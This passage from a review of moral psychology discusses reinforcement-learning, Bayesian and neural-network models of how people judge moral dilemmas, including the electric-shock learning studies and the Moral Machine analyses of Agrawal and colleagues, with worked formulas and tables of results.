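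A numerical model of the bargain would help here, because it could predict unequal splits when one party has more to lose. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, work towards a probabilistic model of this sort. Radkani and Saxe, in *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*, argue for another shortcut, in which people save effort by leaving decisions to legitimate representatives. This is plausible, but every new shortcut makes the theory harder to refute unless the theory's supporters can predict when people will use it. To do that, they would need to measure the effort each method takes independently of the verdicts they are trying to explain.

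### What a good fit leaves open

These experiments are best at showing which variables affect a verdict and how they combine. In the fishing stories, for instance, the number of interested people mattered mainly when it crossed the threshold, which rules out any model that only adds a penalty for each person. But comparing models can't rule out one that nobody has written down, so the problem of underdetermination remains.

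A participant in the fishing experiment could estimate the welfare in two imagined worlds and subtract one from the other, as the formula does. Or they could notice that 19 people want the hook and that the lake can't support more than seven, and reject the act without estimating anything. Both methods give the same verdicts because the story states the threshold. Stories in which the damage builds up gradually would make the second method harder to use.

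Some researchers have tried to observe the steps more directly. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* reports a study that tracked participants' mouse movements as they answered, to see when information about intent, outcome and causation began to affect those movements. The paper combines Cushman's account of what people consider with Malle's account of the order in which they consider it. As in earlier work, all three kinds of information affected the final judgments. But the evidence that their effects over time differed between wrongness and blame judgments was unstable, appearing only in parts of the trials and for certain combinations of intent and outcome.

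The models may also require too much computation outside simple vignettes. In the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, an intention is the smallest set of boxes whose deletion would change the plan. The diagram for the ordinary switch case has eight boxes, so there are 255 possible sets to delete. A diagram with 30 boxes has more than a billion. A program could save time by trying the smallest sets first, but people would also need a shortcut, and the model doesn't specify one.

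Researchers also do much of the interpretation before running a model. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues drew the influence diagrams themselves, and Levine and colleagues told participants how many people were interested and when the fish would die out. Levine and colleagues also decided which permission to universalise. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the principle could be that everybody may use it, that everybody may use it on 17 July, or that everybody called John may use it. They acknowledge that they don't know how people choose between such principles. The choice can affect the verdict, since a permission for people called John probably wouldn't harm the lake.

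Some researchers have begun to replace these hand-made inputs. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) point out that vignettes usually state what a person did and thought. In their own model, they use people's intuitive understanding of physics and psychology to infer whether an agent wanted to cause harm or prevent it. In one experiment in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants drew their own diagram of what caused what before they judged anyone. A researcher then sorted the drawings by whether the first agent affected the victim only through the second agent or also directly. Drawings like these could show whether a model fails because people combine the facts differently or because they understood the story differently. Language models can now supply this kind of input too, so researchers can run hand-written models on many more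 stories than they could diagram by hand.

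## Experiments that test learning algorithms taken from AI

The models in the previous section start from values that a researcher supplies, such as 1 for each life saved. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how an agent can learn from rewards and punishments, may explain where such values come from. It also provides the clearest case of psychologists turning an algorithm from AI into a hypothesis about moral judgment.

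Computer scientists devised the main algorithms for machines, and neuroscientists later found signs of one of them in the brain. When a macaque repeatedly sees a cue and then gets juice, its dopamine neurons at first fire when the juice arrives. After training they fire at the cue instead, as the algorithm predicts.

### Cached values and calculated values

A model-free learner stores, or caches, one number for each action in each kind of situation. After acting, it moves that number part of the way towards the reward it received:

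Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(R − Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the cached value of action a, R is the reward (negative for a punishment), and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for pushing people, and α is 0.2. If a push ends in tears and a telling-off, with R = −10, the value falls to −2. A second such push lowers it to −3.6. The value summarizes what has followed pushing, without recording why. In a fuller version of the rule, R also includes the cached value of the best action available next, so an early step can get credit for a much later reward.

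A model-based learner stores a model of the world, which covers what each action tends to lead to and how good each result is. It can learn the value V(s) of a result s in the same way, but it works out the value of an action afresh each time:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(R − V(s))

Q(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s)

P(s | a) is the probability of result s after action a, and the sum runs over all possible results. If pushing someone out of the path of a car has a 90% chance of saving them, worth 10, and a 10% chance of injuring them, worth −10, the push is worth 9 − 1 = 8. This value doesn't depend on what happened in the playground.

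Calculating is more flexible than caching, but it takes far more computation when there are many possible actions and results. In some experiments, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then feeds it until it is full. Under some conditions the rat still presses the lever, as a model-free learner would, because the cached value of pressing has not changed. Under other conditions it stops, so rats seem to have both kinds of learning.

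### "Don't do that" and "save more people"

In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed that these two kinds of learning underlie the conflict people feel in the footbridge case. Cushman was dissatisfied with Greene's contrast between emotion and reasoning. He argued that choosing five lives over one takes a preference as well as arithmetic, and that an emotional reaction to the push has to depend on information about the act. He proposed instead that one system assigns value to actions and the other to outcomes. Greene (2017) used the same distinction to assess the strengths and weaknesses of intuitive judgment.

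Suppose a person combines the two values using a weight w between 0 and 1:

total = w × outcome value + (1 − w) × cached value

The person approves of an act if the total is above 0, the value of doing nothing. Killing one person to save five has an outcome value of 5 − 1 = 4. If pushing has a cached value of −10, the total is 4w − 10(1 − w) = 14w − 10, which is positive only if w is above about 0.71. Flipping a switch has rarely led to anything bad, so its cached value is near 0, and even a small weight on outcomes is enough for approval.

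| Act | Cached value | Outcome value | Approved if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a switch to save five | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Push a man to save five | −10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Push a man to save fifty | −10 | 49 | 0.17 |

These numbers are invented, and a hand-written model that deducted 10 points for pushing would give the same verdicts. Reinforcement learning adds the claim that the −10 comes from experience of what pushing usually leads to. The proposal also suggests why people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. Cached values attach to particular actions, and doing nothing, which is an option in every situation, has no such history.

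*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) adds a third system, called Pavlovian, which responds by reflex to anything that predicts something good or bad. A prediction of screams and gore, for example, tends to suppress action of any kind. Each system assigns a value to each possible action, and a formula converts the summed values into the probability of each choice. The third system makes the theory more realistic about the brain, but it also gives the theory another way to explain a refusal to push.

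### Harmless violence

The best-known evidence for cached values comes from an experiment in which people pretended to hurt someone. *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) describes how participants pointed a fake gun at an experimenter and smacked a baby doll on a table. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, even though they knew nobody would get hurt. The reaction was stronger when they performed the acts than when they watched someone else do so. If they had only been imagining the injuries such acts usually cause, watching should have had much the same effect.

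As with the rat and the lever, the experimenters removed the outcome, and the response to the action remained. But they measured aversion, and as Ayars points out, participants surely didn't think it was wrong to smack a doll. Researchers later tried to connect aversion to moral judgment with a questionnaire. They asked people how upset they would feel about harmless acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and about harmful sights, such as a footballer breaking a leg. People who disliked the harmless acts more were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. Dislike of the harmful sights predicted these verdicts weakly at best.

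Ayars replies that the link is only a correlation. Someone who firmly accepts a rule against killing might condemn the push because it breaks the rule, and might dislike pretending to stab people because that resembles breaking it. The rule would then explain both answers without a cached value.

### Trading other people's pain for money

Crockett and others have also studied harm with real consequences. In experiments that *Modeling Morality in 3-D* reviews, a participant chose between options that differed in how much money the participant would receive and how many painful electric shocks someone would suffer. The shocks went either to the participant or to an anonymous stranger. The formula that best described the choices gives the more harmful option this value:

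V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ measures aversion to harm. The higher V is, the more likely the person is to choose the harmful option. For example, if the harmful option brings 10 more units of money and 5 more shocks, someone with a κ of 0.6 values it at 4 − 3 = 1 and will probably take it. Someone with a κ of 0.7 values it at 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 and will probably refuse.

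Across several studies, κ was higher on average when the stranger received the shocks, meaning that people gave up more money to spare a stranger than to spare themselves. An independent group found the same result with a different method. This is surprising because most theories of generosity assume that people value others' welfare no more than their own.

People might find a stranger's pain worse than their own, or they might find money less attractive when it is earned by hurting someone. The formula can't separate these explanations, because κ is an exchange rate between money and pain. Brain scans supported the second explanation. In people who were more averse to harming the stranger than themselves, the dorsal striatum, part of the brain's system for valuing things, responded less to money earned by shocking the stranger. The difference between their brain responses to their own pain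 and to the stranger's did not predict this preference.

Participants in one of these studies also judged other people's choices. They assigned more blame when a choice caused more shocks and less when it brought more profit, so shocks and profit affected both their choices and their judgments. This is useful evidence about how people weigh outcomes, but a poor test of cached values. An aversion to the act of harming would most naturally appear as a fixed penalty for hurting someone at all, while the penalty in this formula rises with every shock.

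### Learning to avoid harming others

A better test has to separate the two kinds of learning, and the usual method is the two-step task. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) adapted it to electric shocks in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*. On each trial, participants chose between two abstract pictures. Each picture led to its own "zone" about 70% of the time and to the other picture's zone the rest of the time. In the zone, participants made a second choice, which led to a shock or no shock. The chances of a shock changed gradually, so participants had to keep learning.

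The unusual trials distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose someone chooses picture A, reaches the zone that normally follows picture B, and gets a shock. A model-free learner associates the shock with A and switches to B. A model-based learner takes into account that B usually leads to the dangerous zone, so it chooses A again.

Lockwood and colleagues analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people. The shocks were for the participant in half the trials and for a stranger in the other half. The participant had only seen the stranger waving from behind a door. The researchers delivered 10% of the accumulated shocks at the end. People mixed the two strategies, but the average weight on model-based learning was 0.55 when protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger. The difference came mainly from trials after a shock, when people were quicker to abandon a choice that had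 just hurt the stranger than one that had just hurt themselves.

Lockwood and colleagues think it unlikely that people simply made less effort for a stranger, though their results don't rule this out. People took as long to decide for the stranger as for themselves, rated the stranger's shocks as just as unpleasant as their own, and behaved much the same for both after trials without a shock.

The link between this task and moral judgment is less certain. People who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several were also more model-free when learning for the stranger, with a correlation of 0.37, as the theory predicts. Participants also judged 23 violent acts that varied in how much suffering they caused and how unpleasant they would be to perform. But here several signs of model-free learning correlated with greater sensitivity to suffering, and none correlated reliably with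 sensitivity to the unpleasantness of the act, which is the reverse of what Cushman's account predicts. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that model-free learning in their task consisted of reacting to recent harm, so it may have tracked concern about outcomes. Their explanation is reasonable, but it implies that a value learned for an abstract picture in 45 minutes may have little to do with an aversion built up since childhood. These analyses were exploratory, and 36 people are too few to draw firm conclusions about such correlations.

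### Tests with larger samples

In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) compared people's strategies in two-step tasks with their verdicts on 20 dilemmas. Of the four samples (302, 454, 198 and 142 people), two played a game about spaceships and treasure, and two played one about giving shocks to an imaginary person.

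Someone may approve of a sacrifice out of concern for the greater good or out of indifference to the victim. Patil and colleagues separated these tendencies with a method called process dissociation, which uses two versions of each dilemma. One version asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice animals in research that could produce a life-saving drug. In the other, the research could only produce a cosmetic. Let H be the proportion of harmful acts a person rejects when the harm does more good than bad, and L the proportion they reject when it doesn't. The standard calculation is

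U = L − H

D = H / (1 − U)

where U measures concern for the best overall outcome and D measures aversion to causing harm. A person who rejects 90% of the pointless harms and 40% of the useful ones has a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8, so both concerns are strong.

The theory predicts that people who rely more on model-based learning will have a higher U, and Patil and colleagues describe their data as modestly supporting this. The strength of the link depended on the version of the game. When they pooled the games with questionnaires and reasoning tests, the measures were associated with a higher U on average, but they found no link with D. This supports only half of the theory. On the simplest reading, the theory also predicts that people with a low weight in a two-step task will be more averse to causing harm, because the weight measures the balance between the two kinds of learning and people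 with a low weight rely more on cached values.

Careful thought is also less closely tied to considering outcomes than the theory suggests. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. People can deliberately apply a rule such as "do not lie", which doesn't fit well as either a habit or a calculation of outcomes.

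Most two-step tasks also ask participants to choose between pictures, which isn't much like making a moral decision. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, therefore made the first choice a dilemma. A runaway wagon carries explosives and dangerous pathogens. Participants could send it towards a reservoir, where it might give about 100 people a disease that kills 2% of its victims, or down a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. The first option follows the rules, and the second is meant to follow from weighing harms and benefits. Participants faced the choice 125 times, and in 30% of trials a computer error sent the wagon the other way. Either destination could turn out well or badly.

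The table gives the estimated probability that the 130 participants repeated their previous choice.

| What happened last time | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wagon went where they sent it | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| Computer error | 88.6% | 88.7% |

Tahmasebi and colleagues interpret this as a mixture of the two kinds of learning. After an error, a good outcome should make a model-free learner repeat the choice and a model-based learner change it, so the two effects could cancel. In their fitted model, model-based learning had an average weight of 45%. Participants' weights were unrelated to their scores on any of the scales of moral attitudes and reasoning, although the study was probably too small to detect such links.

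But a single process could produce the same pattern. A participant might learn from an outcome only when the wagon obeyed the order, reasoning sensibly that an accident caused by a faulty computer is no evidence about whether the decision was good. Outcomes would then matter after normal trials but not after errors, which is what the table shows. The effects are also small, since people repeated their choice nearly nine times out of ten whatever had happened. Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that participants learned about particular tracks or keys rather than whether to trust rules or calculation. They plan experiments that change the dilemma from trial to trial, which would help distinguish these two kinds of learning.

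### Personal histories and new acts

If cached values drive the verdict on the footbridge case, people with different experiences of pushing should judge it differently, but Ayars doubts that they do. Boys use and watch more physical violence than girls, yet in a sample of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to approve of such sacrifices. People from different cultures and levels of education also give similar verdicts, and children as young as three condemn the push. These comparisons are weak evidence because the groups differ in many other ways, and a little experience might be enough to give everyone a strongly negative value for pushing.

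Cushman predicted, more specifically, that pushing someone in an unusual way should seem less wrong than pushing them with the hands, even with equal force and contact. Ayars cites a small piece of evidence against this. People were just as likely to condemn the agent for pushing the man with a long pole as with the hands, though few people have ever seen anyone pushed with a pole.

The pole example raises a wider objection, which is that a cached value sums up past results and so seems unable to explain judgments of wholly new acts. Almost none of the participants who pointed a fake gun at an experimenter can have shot someone before. Putting a substance in a drink usually has pleasant results, yet people readily condemn poisoning one person to save five.

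Defenders reply that people can learn from watching others or from being told what happens, though Ayars notes that the brain signals linked to this kind of learning are weaker when people observe an outcome than when they cause it. Defenders also reply that a cached value can attach to a broad category. If "harm a person" has a negative value because of past outcomes, a new way of harming someone gets the same value as soon as the judge recognises it as harm.

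Crockett's reply draws on Dyna, a class of AI algorithms in which an agent imagines actions using its model of the world, then updates its cached values as if the results had been real. With a learning rate of 0.1, imagining ten shootings worth −10 each would take the cached value of shooting from 0 to about −6.5. This explains an aversion to acts that people have never performed, but only if they imagined typical cases beforehand. If someone first met an act in a trolley story, a faithful simulation would count the five people saved as well as the one killed. It would push the cached value towards +4, and the conflict that the theory is meant to explain would disappear.

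So the objection defeats only the version of the theory in which values attach solely to familiar movements. The theory survives if values attach to broad categories, but much of the judgment then depends on how a person sorts a new act into a category. To recognise that slipping powder into a glass is a killing, a person has to work out causes and intentions, much as Mikhail's moral grammar does before it applies any rule. A cached value for "killing a person" would then be hard to distinguish from a rule against killing, unless experiments could show that the value changes gradually with experience.

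### Harm as a means

The theory also has to explain why people judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. Cushman proposes that the mind can cache values for choosing a goal as well as for moving a limb. Pushing the man requires adopting the subgoal of harming someone, which has usually ended badly, whereas flipping the switch only requires adopting the subgoal of diverting a train.

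Ayars objects that this compares the wrong things. People who flip the switch know it will kill someone, so the theory has to show that intended harm has had worse results than foreseen harm. The two are equally bad for the victim. Intended harm might bring more punishment, but everyday life has few examples of foreseen harm that everyone excuses. A child who grabs one thing from a crowded shelf will still get told off if they knew the rest would fall and break.

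Crockett attributes the distinction to "pruning", a tendency to stop thinking along any path that leads to something unpleasant. In the switch case, the one death and the five rescues lie on separate paths, so a person can neglect the death and still count the rescues. When a trapdoor drops a man in front of the train, the rescues come after his death on the same path, so the person neglects both. If pruning halves the weight of everything on an unpleasant path, flipping the switch is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and opening the trapdoor is worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2, although each kills one person and saves five.

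This ingenious idea predicts that people give too little weight to deaths that are side effects. Pruning can't be complete, because participants in the experiment by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues objected more when the person on the side track was the agent's brother. An experiment could measure how much weight people give each death by varying the number of people on the side track and the number in the train's path after a trapdoor opens.

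### Learning a rule from a few examples

Ayars thinks that aversion alone cannot produce a moral verdict. Someone who lives through several armed robberies in cafés may come to dread cafés, but won't think it wrong to visit them. A moral verdict may also require a rule, perhaps backed by aversion. Mikhail argues that children could not learn the necessary rules from experience. Few adults can state the doctrine of double effect, so they can hardly teach it, and children hear only scattered corrections that fit many possible rules. Noam Chomsky had used the same argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, to claim that much of grammar is innate.

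Shaun Nichols, with Ayars and others, answered that a rational learner could get further with this evidence than Mikhail supposed. They drew on Bayesian learning, in which a learner gives each hypothesis a probability and raises it when the hypothesis predicts the evidence better than its rivals do. Suppose a child is unsure whether a rule forbids only making a mess or also forbids leaving a mess that someone else made. If the narrow rule covers 10 kinds of behaviour and the wide rule covers 20, and examples come at random from whatever the rule forbids, then

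P(n examples | rule) = (1 / number of behaviours covered)ⁿ

Each example of someone making a mess is twice as likely under the narrow rule. If the child starts out undecided, the narrow rule has a probability of 67% after one example, 89% after three and 97% after five. The child doesn't need to be told that leaving a mess is allowed, because the absence of such cases from the examples is evidence that it is.

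In their experiments, adults saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then decided what else it forbade. After a single example of someone breaking the rule by deliberately causing an outcome, participants inferred that the rule did not forbid merely allowing that outcome. They learned this faster than the calculation above would suggest, so they must have expected narrow rules from the start.

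This expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols later found that experience can change it. Participants who first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome than participants who first learned three rules against causing one. People may therefore expect narrow rules because most of the rules they have learned were narrow.

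These experiments weaken Mikhail's argument, but they don't show how children learn. The participants were adults who had already spent a lifetime learning rules. The calculation also assumes that examples are drawn at random from everything the rule forbids. If parents correct only what they notice, and active misbehaviour is easier to notice, the lack of other examples is much weaker evidence about the rule. The learner also starts with the candidate rules and the concepts of causing, allowing and intending, and a defender of innate morality could say that these are the innate part. The doctrine of double effect is even harder to learn, because the learner must discover how much good is enough to excuse a foreseen harm.

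### Learning whose interests count

In 2017 Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used Bayesian learning to model how children learn whose welfare matters and by how much. In their model, a person values an outcome by adding up the welfare of everyone affected, with each person's welfare multiplied by a weight. The weights come from general principles, such as favoring relatives, favoring members of one's group, or weighting everyone equally. The learner watches other people's choices and infers the principles that best explain them.

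Suppose a child sees three people each save a brother or sister rather than two strangers. The child could infer three separate attachments, but a single principle that relatives count for more explains all three choices. The child can also use that principle to predict what a fourth person will do for a cousin the child has never met. The child then adjusts its own principles towards those of people it cares about, while trying to keep them consistent with its attachments.

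The model shows that a learner of this kind could acquire broad moral attitudes from a few noisy observations. The researchers tested it in simulations and did not compare it with children's judgments, so it does not show that children learn this way. It also covers only trade-offs between people's welfare. A child who learned exactly how much weight to give a brother's welfare would still have no reason to distinguish killing as a means from killing as a side effect.

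Nobody can assign children at random to different moral upbringings, which is a problem for all these theories, but simulations could help. Julia Haas, who later led the work on the facsimile problem, proposed in 2020 that researchers study moral learning in gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which an agent moves between squares and learns from rewards. Her main example is based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. An agent in this gridworld would learn to balance profit against fairness.

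Researchers could give identical agents different histories, see which later choices differ, and then look for the same differences in people. They could also give a model-free agent and a model-based agent the same history and look for situations where they would behave differently. But the designer has to decide how rewarding fair dealing is, so an agent may learn to be fair only because of that decision.

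## Models fitted to large sets of moral choices

The experiments described so far could only test factors that a researcher had already thought of. A neural network trained on millions of moral choices can pick up patterns that no theory predicted, but it stores them in thousands of weights that are very hard to interpret. Some psychologists therefore use a network to find where a theory that people can understand goes wrong, and then revise the theory themselves.

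### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and others created to gauge public opinion about self-driving cars. In each dilemma a car's brakes have failed, and the visitor decides whether it should stay in its lane and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups contain up to twenty kinds of character, including a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal. Visitors from more than 200 countries made roughly 40 million decisions.

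Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed 15,226,477 of these decisions, all from dilemmas in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They began with three hand-written models. Each model gives both groups a value, v, and then predicts the probability that a person will save the group on the left:

P(save left) = e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

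If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%. If the left-hand value is higher by 1, it is 73%.

The "utilitarian" model adds up the characters in a group:

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ

Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i in the group, and uᵢ is the weight of that type, estimated from the data. The name fits only loosely, because the weights can make an executive count for more than a homeless man.

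The "deontological" model ignores who is in the group and looks only at principles:

v = Σ λₘfₘ

The term fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to the group and 0 otherwise, and λₘ is the strength of the principle. Agrawal and colleagues included two principles. One lowers a group's value if the car would have to swerve to save it, and the other lowers it if the group's members are crossing illegally.

The hybrid model adds the two sums together:

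v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

It has 22 weights, one for each kind of character and one for each principle.

The network received the same facts as 42 numbers: twenty counts for each group, the car's lane and the state of the crossing signal. It had three hidden layers of 32 units and over three thousand adjustable weights. Unlike the hybrid model, it could give a character a different value depending on who else was present. It predicted worse than the hand-written models when trained on small samples. In an earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), it predicted better than they did once it had more than about 100,000 choices to learn from.

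### Why a network can be a better guide than the data

The usual way to improve a model, looking at its largest residuals (the differences between its predictions and what people did), works badly with a very large dataset. Suppose 100 people judge a dilemma on which the population is evenly split. By chance alone, the observed percentage will typically be off by about 5 points. Across 10,000 such dilemmas, the largest of these errors will be about 20 points, and that dilemma will rank near the top of the residuals even if the model is perfect.

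Agrawal and colleagues state the problem formally. Let f be the true proportion of people who would make a certain choice, g the hand-written model's prediction, and y the observed proportion, which equals f plus random noise with variance σ². Then, averaged over dilemmas,

(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

The first term on the right is the model's real error, which is what a researcher wants to see. The second is noise. Now replace the data with the network's prediction, n:

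(n − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(n − f) + (n − f)²

The two extra terms depend on the network's own error, n − f, which shrinks as the network is trained on more data. Once their sum averages less than σ², the gap between the two models is a better guide to the hand-written model's real mistakes than the gap between that model and the data. Nobody can observe f, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had reached this point when the network began to outperform the hand-written model. They call the method Scientific Regret Minimization because it focuses on errors that a better model could have avoided.

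The hybrid model's largest residual against the data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of the 649 people who judged it, 99.4% chose to kill the humans, whereas the hybrid model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues then found 44 very similar dilemmas, and in each of them between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans. The preference for pets was therefore almost certainly not real, but a researcher who trusted the data would have started by trying to explain it.

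Agrawal and colleagues call this result noise, but it can't be the ordinary random noise in their equations. If the true figure were 16.8%, a result of 99.4% from 649 independent people would be more than 50 standard errors away. Something must have gone wrong with the records, such as one visitor submitting the same answer hundreds of times. The network is still useful here because it learns from neighbouring dilemmas, so a single corrupted one has little effect on its predictions. But it would also smooth over a real exception that occurred in only one dilemma.

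### From a residual to a principle

A table in the earlier version of the study lists the characters in some of the dilemmas where the network's predictions differed most from the hand-written model's. In one, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in front of the car, and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. The table also gives the proportion of people who saved the woman.

| Source | Saved the woman |
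|---|---|
| People | 77.9% |
| Hand-written model | 41.1% |
| Network | 79.7% |

The hand-written model predicted that most people would save the cat. It gave the woman a higher weight than the cat, but it also applied penalties because she was crossing illegally and was in the car's path. Together, the two penalties were larger than the difference between the weights.

The model's probability of 41.1% means that the woman's side had a value 0.36 lower than the cat's, because ln(0.411/0.589) = −0.36. The network's 79.7% corresponds to a value 1.37 higher, so matching it would require adding about 1.73 to the woman's side. Other large residuals came from similar dilemmas, in which a baby in a stroller, a doctor or an old woman crossed illegally and an animal crossed legally. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that people apply a principle of saving humans over animals, whoever is breaking the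 law. They added this principle to the model as another fₘ and refitted the weights. The new weight did not have to be 1.73, because it had to suit every dilemma of this type.

A second group of residuals pointed to a preference for the young over the old. This contrast and the one from the first group were two of six that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas. The other four were male and female, fat and fit, high and low status, and more and fewer lives. Agrawal and colleagues added all six to their model. In later rounds they separated out doctors and pregnant women, made an exception for criminals, and let each principle vary with the crossing signal and the car's lane.

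The table gives the scores on dilemmas that the models had not seen in training.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| Final readable model | 76.8% |
| Network | 76.8% |
| Empirical upper bound | 80.4% |

The loop closed the gap in accuracy between the hybrid model and the network, but that gap was only 1.2 percentage points, or about one choice in 83. Most of the accuracy came from the 22 weights the researchers started with.

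The upper bound is meant to be a noise ceiling. To calculate it, Agrawal and colleagues found the majority choice in each dilemma and counted how often individuals agreed with it. They used the same answers for both steps, which inflates the result. If only one person judged a dilemma, that person necessarily agrees with the majority. The real ceiling is therefore probably below 80.4%, and there may have been less left for the network to learn than the table suggests.

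They also tried a conventional statistical search. It started with 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three characters, and repeatedly removed those that made no clear difference. The final model had 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8%, lower than that of the hybrid model with just six additions. A contrast such as humans against animals depends on every character on both sides, so a search through pairs and triples could not find it. This is good evidence that a person guided by a network can find structure that a standard search misses, though it helped that the designers had built the six contrasts into the data.

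### Three follow-up experiments

Looking through residuals can easily produce false discoveries, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings on new participants. They preregistered their predictions and recruited 2,086 people online. Each person judged 28 dilemmas, 14 of which were relevant to the predictions.

In the first experiment, people chose whether to save a dog or a man, who was either a criminal, homeless, old or ordinary. They saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the other men, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. Agrawal and colleagues call this the dehumanisation of criminals, because the principle of saving humans over animals does not seem to fully protect criminals.

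The experiment confirms the pattern but doesn't show that dehumanisation explains it. People would also save criminals less often if they simply gave them a low weight, without making an exception to any principle. To separate the two accounts, researchers could replace an ordinary man with a criminal in dilemmas against a dog and in dilemmas against another person. A low weight would lower the criminal's value equally in both, while dehumanisation would lower it further against the dog. This comparison isn't possible in the experiment, because every dilemma included a dog. Agrawal and colleagues did find such a difference in the Moral Machine data, where they had to add a special term to their model for dilemmas between criminals and animals.

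The second experiment concerned children who break the law. In one type of dilemma, a child was on one side and an old adult on the other. In the second type, an ordinary adult joined each side. Under the hybrid model the two extra adults cancel out:

(u_child + u_adult) − (u_old + u_adult) = u_child − u_old

So the model predicts the same choices in both. The Moral Machine data matched this prediction when the children crossed legally or there was no signal. When the children crossed illegally, people saved a child alone more often than a child with an adult (64% versus 52% in one case). Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who doesn't know better but not a group that includes an adult.

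They predicted a difference in the four illegal conditions and none in the other eight. The table gives the size of each difference in percentage points and marks significant ones with an asterisk.

| Car heading for | Children's crossing | Boys | Girls | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's side | legal | 6* | 4 | no difference |
| Children's side | no signal | 2 | 2 | no difference |
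| Children's side | illegal | 7* | 5 | difference |
| Older side | legal | 1 | 1 | no difference |
| Older side | no signal | 1 | 3 | no difference |
| Older side | illegal | 6* | 8* | difference |

Two of the twelve predictions failed. The difference was not significant for girls crossing illegally in front of the car, and it was unexpectedly significant for boys crossing legally in front of it. The other ten predictions held, but the pattern is weaker than that count suggests. When the car was heading for the children, the differences were nearly as large for legal crossing as for illegal crossing. Breaking the law clearly mattered only when the car was heading for the older side. The supplementary table's column labels would reverse the direction of the effect, but this is probably a slip, since the paper's text and the original data agree with each other.

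In the Moral Machine data, adding a second lawbreaker to the older side changed the result by no more than two points. This counts against the simpler explanation that people penalise every lawbreaker, and so penalise a child with an adult twice. If that were the reason, the second older lawbreaker should have helped the children as much as the accompanying adult hurt them.

The third experiment used crossings without a signal, which people might treat as halfway between legal and illegal. Agrawal and colleagues predicted that people would do this when a woman or an athlete was in the car's path, but would judge a man or a large person more harshly. All eight predictions held. For example, 14% saved an adult man when there was no signal, well below the 25% average of the legal and illegal conditions. The figures for an adult woman, 55% and 50%, did not differ significantly. Agrawal and colleagues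 suggest that people deny the benefit of the doubt to those they value less.

However, the original choice formula can produce the same asymmetry without any such bias. Suppose that crossing legally always adds 1.6 to a person's value and crossing illegally always subtracts 1.6. Starting from 14% for the man, the formula gives 45% if he crosses legally and 3% if he crosses illegally, an average of 24%. Starting from 55% for the woman, it gives 86% and 20%, an average of 53%. The man's average is well above his starting point because the formula turns values into probabilities along a curve, so when the starting probability is low, a step up changes it more than an equal step down. With the same 1.6 throughout, the formula comes within about six percentage points of all eight averages in the experiment. Agrawal and colleagues had some reason to look for a real bias, because their model already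 contained this curve and still missed the pattern in the Moral Machine data. But their experiment compared percentages with percentages, so it can't show whether the asymmetry comes from a bias or from the curve.

### What the readable model explains

The final model can be written out in full, which is an advantage over the network, but its 211 weights are hard to interpret one at a time. For example, a dog has a weight of 0.333, almost the same as a man's 0.339 and well above a large man's 0.165. This doesn't mean that people value a dog as much as a man, because the model represents most of the preference for humans in a separate principle about humans and animals. A character's weight only makes sense alongside all the principles that apply to it.

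People chose the network's 42 inputs. These specified who was present, so the network did not have to identify a doctor from a picture. It could combine the inputs in new ways but could not learn the importance of anything they left out, such as what the car's owner had intended.

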